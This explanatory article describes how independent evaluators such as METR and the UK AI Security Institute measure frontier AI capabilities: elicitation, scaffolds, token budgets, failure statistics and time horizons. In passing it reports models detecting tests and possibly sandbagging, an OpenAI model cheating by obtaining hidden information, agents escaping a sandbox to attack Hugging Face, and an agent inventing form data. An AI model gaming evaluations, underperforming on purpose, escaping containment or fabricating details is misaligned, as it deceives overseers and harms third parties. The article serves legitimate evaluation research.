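# How independent evaluators report AI capabilities that are hard to measure

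## What outside evaluators do, and why some capabilities are hard to measure

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its systems or review its claims about them. They mostly study frontier models, the few general-purpose systems that lead the field at a given time. They often examine whether a model could do something dangerous, such as guide a novice towards a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or carry out AI research without human direction. Developers act on the results, and may make a model decline certain requests from the public if tests show strong ability in hacking or biology, or postpone its release if they show bad behaviour.

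The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models given tools that let them plan and act on a computer. Business Standard reports that METR has about 35 staff. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for deceptive and other unwanted behaviour, and Redwood Research focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does related work. METR lists it as both a partner and a donor.

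### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An evaluator who tests a model sets it tasks and scores the attempts. The finding concerns that model, with those tools, on those tasks.

Outside evaluators also review risk reports, which are developers' published arguments about how much risk their systems pose and why. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which a test score cannot show. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026) found the evidence for that argument inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model that had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also did not address the possibility that AI could greatly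 speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation.

An audit checks a company against fixed criteria and holds it to account for the result. Little of that exists yet for frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes outside assessment of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks as limited, in part because nobody has standardised such audits. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". METR's closest work to an audit is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally and draws on private information from all four. METR states that it did not design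 the exercise to provide robust accountability, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public disclosure.

All this developed within about four years. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, as she told TIME in 2024. Her group began as ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center. The group's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 12 tasks. The group became METR in December 2023. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through actions of their own. METR's *November 2025 progress report* then announced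 a move from assessing single models to periodically assessing each company as a whole, and the four-company exercise of early 2026 put this into practice. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which, according to Business Standard, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models, for several days. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership that gives evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access close to an employee's, and executives of six AI companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

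### Capability, propensity, risk and threshold

Four terms recur in evaluators' findings, and a cyberattack from the 2023 study illustrates how they differ. Kinniment and colleagues told an agent to obtain a particular student's university login by phishing, which means sending a fraudulent email that tricks the reader into giving up a password. The student was real and had agreed to take part.

Capability concerns whether the agent can do this under favourable conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, so capability is a matter of degree. An agent might write a plausible email but fail to build the fake website.

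Propensity is what the system tends to do. Developers had trained both models to refuse unethical requests, and in one attempt at the phishing task the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. A human overseer replaced each refusal with a line in which the agent agreed to make a plan, then let it continue, because the team wanted to know what the agents could do, regardless of what they tended to do. A study of propensity would have kept the refusals and counted them.

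Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same definition underlies the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The risk from phishing depends on many factors that no test of the model measures: who has access, how many messages they send, how well universities protect their accounts, and whether anyone is watching for misuse. A highly capable model with good safeguards can pose less risk than a mediocre one used by thousands of fraudsters.

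A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The version of OpenAI's policy summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has two such levels for cybersecurity. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have security controls and safeguards in place. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Developers base thresholds on capability partly because tests measure capability more directly than risk. Their frameworks rarely include explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

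Thresholds also affect what evaluators must try to prove. A developer that wants to release a model without the stronger safeguards needs a finding that the model lacks the capability under all conditions a determined user could arrange.

### Why the measurement is hard

The most obvious obstacle is time, because the activities that cause most concern last weeks, months or longer, and tests are shorter. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could earn money, buy computing power, copy itself and adapt to setbacks without help. They reasoned that an agent that managed all this might go on to have years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, and that an evaluator would have to consider what it could accomplish with them. Their 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to modifying a small language model. According to the *International AI Safety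 Report 2026*, the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and the length of task they could manage was doubling roughly every seven months. Tests therefore become outdated quickly. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer limits estimates of their capability, and its replacement has to contain longer and harder tasks.

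Results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a system's best performance out of it through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. Each of the four agents in the 2023 study combined a model with a scaffold, a program that feeds it instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. The study warned that its results "do not upper-bound the risk" from a model, since someone else might write a better scaffold, build custom tools or train the model further. It added that further training could produce much more competent agents even if it did not target these tasks. METR staff told TIME that they give models as many advantages as possible, but even then a later user may find something the evaluator missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because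 performance varies so much with the prompt and the examples chosen.

A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, which METR (2026), in a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, defines as a scenario in which an AI system detects that it is in an evaluation. A model that detects this may behave better than it would elsewhere, or perform worse on a dangerous task than it could. When Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model, the model remarked so often that it might be under test that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement that NPR reports, that evaluators are losing the ability to assess models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results are hard to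 carry over to other settings, but also that there is fairly strong evidence against current systems gaming their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. His second point is about models' goals and does not settle how much a particular score understates what a model can do.

Evaluators also cannot release a pathogen or cause other real harm to test a model, so they have to use a proxy. In the phishing task, they gave the agent an email account and a debit card, intercepted every message it sent, and wrote the student's replies themselves. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes simulations in which novices work through a core sequence of steps, some with access to a model and some without, so that researchers can compare how often each group succeeds. These experiments, known as uplift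 trials, test more directly than a written exam whether a model would help an attacker. They still omit the attacker's persistence and the obstacles outside the laboratory, and specialists have to judge how much those matter.

These problems are hard to correct for because they can push a result in either direction. A system can look less capable than it is because of weak elicitation or because it holds back when it detects a test. It can look more capable than it is if its training data included the test questions, or if it is tested in controlled conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between impressive results in controlled settings and poorer ones in practice. Some models also cheat. According to Business Standard, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly obtained hidden information that could help it in difficult evaluations.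 A score may therefore be too low for one reason and too high for another, and evaluators have no good way to tell which error is larger.

### Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

An evaluator in that position naturally wants a conservative finding, but "conservative" has two opposite meanings here.

An evaluator who uses evidential caution does not credit a system with a capability until somebody has shown it. Like a careful scientist, this evaluator reports a lower bound, the least capability that the evidence allows, and so errs towards low estimates. An evaluator who uses the precautionary assumption treats a system as having a dangerous capability until the evidence rules it out. More like a safety regulator, this evaluator works from an upper bound, the most capability that the evidence allows, and so errs towards high estimates.

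Engineers also use "conservative" for both low and high estimates, but this causes little harm because everyone knows that the safe estimate is low for a bridge's strength and high for the traffic it must bear. For an AI capability, the safe direction depends on how the estimate will be used. A low estimate is prudent for a company deciding whether to trust a model with its accounts, but a high estimate of the same capability is prudent for someone worried about cyberattacks.

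The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a July 2026 document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, shows how easily this causes confusion. It correctly points out that the worst behaviour testers find can only be a lower bound on the worst a model might do, since they may have missed something. It then calls most AI risk evaluations "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks", using "conservatively" in the evidential sense. In nuclear safety, a conservative analysis overstates the danger, so a reader from that field who misses the second half of the phrase will take it to mean the opposite. If someone quotes only the words "conservatively biased", that reader will think the evaluations err on the side of safety.

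The document describes efforts to "reduce the conservative bias" by testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, giving it tools, or making small changes to its internal workings, but a regulator would call each of those steps more conservative. It also reports that some developers have been unable to rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, which is a precautionary way to state a finding.

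Developers' policies use the precautionary assumption at several points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of such policies, reproduces a milder version from one developer. If preliminary tests cannot rule out proficiency in a hazardous capability, the company will test in more depth, with stronger elicitation, before deciding on safeguards.

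In the phishing task, one agent, built on GPT-4, researched the wrong person, someone with the target's name, and based its email on that mistake. None of the four agents in the study got beyond the easiest of the 12 tasks.

An evaluator who practises evidential caution would report that the agents did not carry out a targeted phishing attack, and that the study gives no evidence that GPT-4 or Claude could do so. One who starts from the precautionary assumption would report that four agents failed in a small pilot, that nobody had trained the models for the task, and that the result does not rule out a competent phishing agent built on the same models. This evaluator would add that developers should plan for that possibility until agents also fail a stronger test. Both reports are accurate, but they treat the missing evidence differently, and a reader could find the first reassuring and the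 second alarming. Kinniment and colleagues drew both kinds of conclusion. They judged their agents far from able to replicate and adapt on their own, but added that the evaluations were inadequate to rule this out for agents of the near future.

If an agent had obtained the password, the two evaluators would have agreed at once that it could. Their different meanings of "conservative" lead to different conclusions only when a system fails a test or when nobody has a hard enough test to run. The lack of a hard enough test is becoming common for the most worrying capabilities, as METR's review of Anthropic's argument on automated research shows. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. This puts the burden of proof on the reassuring claim, though METR did not claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Some of the evidence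 that changed METR's mind accumulated only after the model's release. In its March review of sabotage risk, METR likewise admitted that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Evaluators who have to report before release don't have this kind of evidence.

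## What a success or a failure on a test shows

A failure on a test supports a much weaker conclusion than a success, so evaluators with opposite ideas of caution disagree when a system fails. For example, in spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It did not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment).

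The three successes showed that the model could attack a network of that kind under the conditions of the test. Those conditions were favourable because nobody defended the network, the model already had access to it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

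The failure on Cooling Tower proved much less. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of the range, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show any weakness at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

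A success on a test is more informative than a failure. An attempt succeeds only if the model can do the task, the prompt is clear, the tools work, the computing budget is large enough, and the task itself is sound. If any of these conditions is not met, the attempt fails, and the score of zero does not show which one. A success rules out all of these problems, provided the model did not cheat, look up a leaked answer or rely on a person for the hard part.

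### The arithmetic of repeated failure

An evaluator can respond to a failure by trying again, but a model may fail many times in a row at a task it can complete. If the model has the same chance *p* of completing the task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an evaluator who stops after 20 attempts will see no successes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 attempts, the evaluator would see at least one success about 95% of the time.

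The same formula gives an upper bound when an evaluator has seen only failures. After 20 straight failures, the bound is the value of *p* at which that result would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives about 14%. If the model's true chance of success were higher, 20 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The upper bound is 95% after one failure and 45% after five. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

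These bounds apply to a single attempt, and attackers can usually make several. A model with a 14% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 78% of the time. To show with the same 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of any success, an evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make, or roughly 5,800 if the attacker can make 100. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a long run, so 5,800 such runs on one task would cost nearly $60,000.

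Real tests also violate the formula's assumptions, usually in ways that make the true bound higher. The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run and ended the run once three answers in a row meant the same thing. When the models got no feedback on whether they were right, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way. Twenty answers from such a run provide little more evidence than the few distinct ones among them. Separate runs are better, but a misleading prompt will mislead the model in all of them. If every attempt fails for the same reason, 20 failures provide no more evidence than one.

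The formula also assumes that the chance of success is the same on every attempt, which is false when an evaluator pools tasks of differing difficulty. Suppose a model always fails three tasks and has a 30% chance of success on a fourth. If it attempts each task five times, it will fail all 20 attempts about 17% of the time. The pooled calculation would then give an upper bound of 14%, less than half the model's real chance on the fourth task. The formula is no use at all if a task is broken, because even a thousand failures on a task nobody could complete are not evidence about the model.

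Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. A better prompt or a larger budget changes *p*, and the evaluator cannot measure that change by repeating tests with the old set-up.

### How much elicitation changes a score

Evaluators usually start with the scaffold because it determines both the prompts and the tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold was a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points lower with the simple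 loop than with the best alternative. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was only about 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

The 28 points may overstate the effect of prompting and planning, because the simple loop had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds and Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs. METR (2026) found almost no difference when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. The agents worked alone on these tasks, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively,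 and GPT-5 sometimes addressed a user who did not exist. The two studies are compatible if a poorly suited scaffold lowers a model's score a lot and improving a reasonably good one raises it only a little.

Changing the scaffold sometimes had a far larger effect on older models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

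Evaluators measure a model's computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from raising the budget and, separately, from letting a model answer more than once.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
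|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

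The two gains of nearly 12 points varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, the models gave their best answers within the usual budget.

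The last column counts the best answer a model gave, whether or not the model knew it was the best. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as by running code. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure of the threat. Someone who asks for medical advice has no such check, and on HealthBench the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

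Token budget has mattered most in tests of hacking. AISI and a second evaluator, Irregular, gave recent models much larger budgets than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. AISI also found that tasks which take people longer require more tokens, so a fixed budget stops models on the longest tasks first, and these are often the tasks safety evaluators most want to know about. For one recent model, the estimated length of task it could complete 80% of the time (its time horizon) rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI still uses the smaller budget for one series of results so that it can compare models over time, and says that these results understate what the models can do.

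An evaluator can check whether the token budget was large enough by plotting success against tokens spent. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it can result from a time limit or a cap on the number of actions as well as from a limit in the model. More tokens do not always help. METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, and its preliminary estimate barely changed. Where more tokens do help, the returns diminish quickly. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

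Evaluators then have to review the failures and fix the incidental ones. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix and do not reflect the model's ability, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. In 2026, for example, METR's own scoring software rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore those runs. Starace's experiment had a similar problem with the software that connected the scaffolds to the models. Counting the affected runs as wrong answers would have halved the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, from 28 points to 14.

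Some failures are difficult to classify. In one METR task, an agent may query a function only a limited number of times, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly used up most of its queries running a script that didn't print the results. One extra line in the prompt might prevent this, but managing limited resources carefully is arguably part of the skill being tested. An evaluator who corrects every such mistake does part of the task for the model. The work is also slow. METR called its full protocol labour-intensive, though it hoped a small, experienced team could complete it within a month.

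Outsiders can do least about further training, because it requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or to a service that adjusts them. The developer can do much more. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones as the earlier one, although ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to tell how much of the difference was luck. An evaluator with the right access could also train a model specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples, such as known software vulnerabilities, but there are no examples of attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

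### Testing for the best case

Elicitation on this scale is too expensive to repeat across hundreds of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes complementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks, usually outside the laboratory. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested, and the evaluators then study the record of what it did instead of calculating a score.

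They base their case on the claim that benchmarks can both overstate and understate a capability. Besides the familiar problems of leaked questions and controlled conditions, benchmarks can overstate a capability because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. Benchmarks can understate a capability because they run on small budgets and because agents fail for trivial reasons, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors) or a limit on how often they can use a service. A person can deal with such an obstacle once, but not in hundreds of runs.

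An average over many tasks helps a business that wants to know how an agent will perform on a typical day, but a government that wants early warning needs to know the best an agent can do with ample money and some help. What is possible under favourable conditions today may soon be cheap and common. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to measure best-case performance.

The evaluators tried the method on an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, asking it to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They meant the coding to be easy because they wanted to see whether the agent could handle the rest, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision arrived ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest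 paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a crash in the supporting software, and one to the agent, which had lost track of where it had stored some login details. A benchmark would probably have recorded a failure at the first of these obstacles. Deciding which problems to count against the agent takes judgement, as the team acknowledges in explaining why it didn't count the crash. Without a careful record of every intervention, readers cannot tell how much the agent did by itself.

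The record also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking anyone, which a score would not have revealed. The evaluators had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval proved that the agent could get an app published but was weak evidence of the app's quality.

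An open-world evaluation cannot establish an upper bound, in the usual sense, on what agents can achieve, although Kapoor and colleagues describe finding the "upper bound" as their aim. The published app is a lower bound, though a much higher one than a cheap test might have given, and a team with more money or a better scaffold could go further. If the agent had failed, a single run would have proved little, because by the formula above the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt would have been 95%. Reading the record partly compensates for this, because the evaluators can see where the agent went wrong and whether the cause was serious.

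A single success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and evaluators can't use it to rank two models when results vary widely from run to run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget where evaluators can afford repeated runs, and publishing the full record so that others can check the interpretation. They found that almost every earlier evaluation of this kind lacked at least one basic element, such as public records, a list of interventions or an account of costs.

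### From "not observed" to "ruled out"

Neither benchmarks nor open-world evaluations can show directly that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions an evaluator has to make to conclude from a set of failed tests that the model lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

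A failure on a test is reassuring only if three assumptions hold. The first is that elicitation was adequate, so that no relevant actor could get more out of the model than the evaluators did. The second is that the test is a valid proxy, meaning that a model that can't pass it can't succeed at the dangerous activity either. This assumption can fail. In Cooling Tower in April 2026, the model got stuck on the office computers, but an attacker who already had access to the industrial equipment would not need that part of the attack. The third is that the evaluators have thought of every route to the harm, including any that a model might find and people would not.

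How far an evaluator can justify these assumptions depends on who would do the harm. If the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can give themselves an advantage by testing versions without safety training, or by training the model for the task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but think that current evaluations very probably fall short. The advantage also disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and a state with its own specialists may match the evaluators anyway. If the concern is a system that acts on its own, evaluators would have to find the true limit of what it can do, because there is no human attacker to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify claiming that this limit has been found. A model might also underperform deliberately, and evaluators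 could then infer little from even a large number of failures.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. This is correct if an upper bound has to hold for every possible set-up, but failures still carry some information. If a model fails the easiest version of a task under several scaffolds, and its success curve stays flat over a wide range of budgets, evaluators have much better grounds for confidence that it lacks the capability than if it fails only at the last step. Barnett and Thiergart reply that a model close to competence in each part of a task might learn what it lacks from the task material as it works. That is a reason to distrust near misses, but it has much less force when a model fails badly at every part.

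An evaluator's claim to have ruled something out is defensible only if it states its conditions. For example, the evaluator can say that a particular kind of attacker, with a given budget and no access to the weights, is very unlikely to get a particular kind of help from this version of the model. Each condition reflects something the evaluator tested or assumed, and a reader can dispute it.

*Declare and Justify* proposes writing this into regulation. Developers would have to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and would have to stop developing high-risk systems if the experts did not find the assumptions very likely to hold. Since the paper also argues that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, a strict regulator would have to stop a great deal of work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also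 examines which assumptions rule out other interpretations of a measurement, but it sets a more flexible standard, under which the evidence an assessor should require depends on how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. On this view, a decision-maker can sometimes act reasonably without knowing exactly why a model failed. The flexible standard seems easier to apply, but it would still require strong evidence for the most dangerous capabilities, where an error could be severe and irreversible.

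### Safety margins for later improvement

A well-supported finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can still become out of date, because people continue to find better ways to use the model after the test. METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin for this. The evaluator estimates how much better elicitation could improve the model's performance before the next round of testing, and the developer strengthens its safeguards once a model comes within that distance of the dangerous level. For example, by AISI's figures, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If 30% is the level that matters, and the evaluator can only test with 2 million tokens, a 5% success rate should already trigger the stronger safeguards.

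The size of the margin depends on who could improve the model. METR considered both the developer, which keeps refining its models between tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders, who could do much more if they stole the weights. When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can retest it before each change and withdraw it if necessary. Nobody can withdraw leaked weights, so the margin for them has to cover every improvement outsiders may discover while the model remains useful.

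The 2026 measurements do not support using a single margin for all tests. A larger budget added 0.3 points on HealthBench but nearly 12 on FrontierMath. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 28 points in one study and made little difference in another. A margin based on METR's software tasks, where four times the budget made almost no difference, would be far too small for AISI's hacking tasks. AISI also points out that large budgets become more accessible as the cost per token falls, so a capability that only a wealthy attacker could afford at the time of the test may later become available to many more people.

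Some developers' policies have applied the same idea to future models. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks relied on a buffer between a dangerous capability and its precursors, the simpler abilities that should appear first. Evaluators test for the precursors, and the developer prepares its safeguards once they appear. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the precursors and the dangerous capability may arrive together, perhaps because a single improvement in training produced both. The first is already a practical problem, since evaluators often schedule tests around releases. Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower and later completed it under the same name, which AISI took as evidence that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new release.

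## How test results become an estimate with an error range

A safety margin requires an initial estimate, which evaluators must calculate from hundreds of separate successes and failures. The best-known method is METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls the resulting chart the most famous in AI.

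Time horizons use human time only as a measure of difficulty, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that many people also overstate the precision of the measurements.

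### From task times to a horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less influence than an ordinary average. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. If nobody has completed a task successfully, a researcher estimates its length. In the suite that METR released in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks had lengths of 8 hours or more. Only 5 of those lengths came from measured human times, and the rest were estimates.

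Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of length has the same effect on the odds of success, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 8 to 16. With a *β* of 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.55, so a model with a 50% chance at 12 hours would have about a 35% chance at 24 hours.

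METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's record of successes and failures most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. The suite has about 80 families of related tasks, and a family of 20 counts as much as four or five unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Suppose a hypothetical model has an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the exponential term has to equal 0.25, so *β* times the number of doublings between *t* and *h* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 12 hours 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. The model would fail about one in five tasks that take a person that long. With a *β* of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours and the 50% horizon would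 still be 12. Published slopes are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm. METR has also written the formula with natural logarithms, and a *β* of 0.6 would then give an 80% horizon of only 1.2 hours.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its estimated horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which of these groups a task falls into can therefore predict the outcome much better than from the horizon alone.

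### Where the error range comes from

METR would have got a different horizon with a different set of tasks. It uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how different. A computer draws task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve to this artificial data set and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval. The computer draws whole families first because a model tends to succeed or fail at related tasks together.

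The interval measures sampling error, the variation that comes from using one limited set of tasks and attempts instead of another. Adding tasks reduces it. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite, raising the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to about 12, while the estimate rose from 4.8 hours to 5.3.

Two models' intervals can overlap widely even when one model is clearly better. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models attempt the same ones. When METR removed seven faulty tasks in a 2025 check, the estimates for GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. Comparisons between models are therefore often more reliable than the individual estimates.

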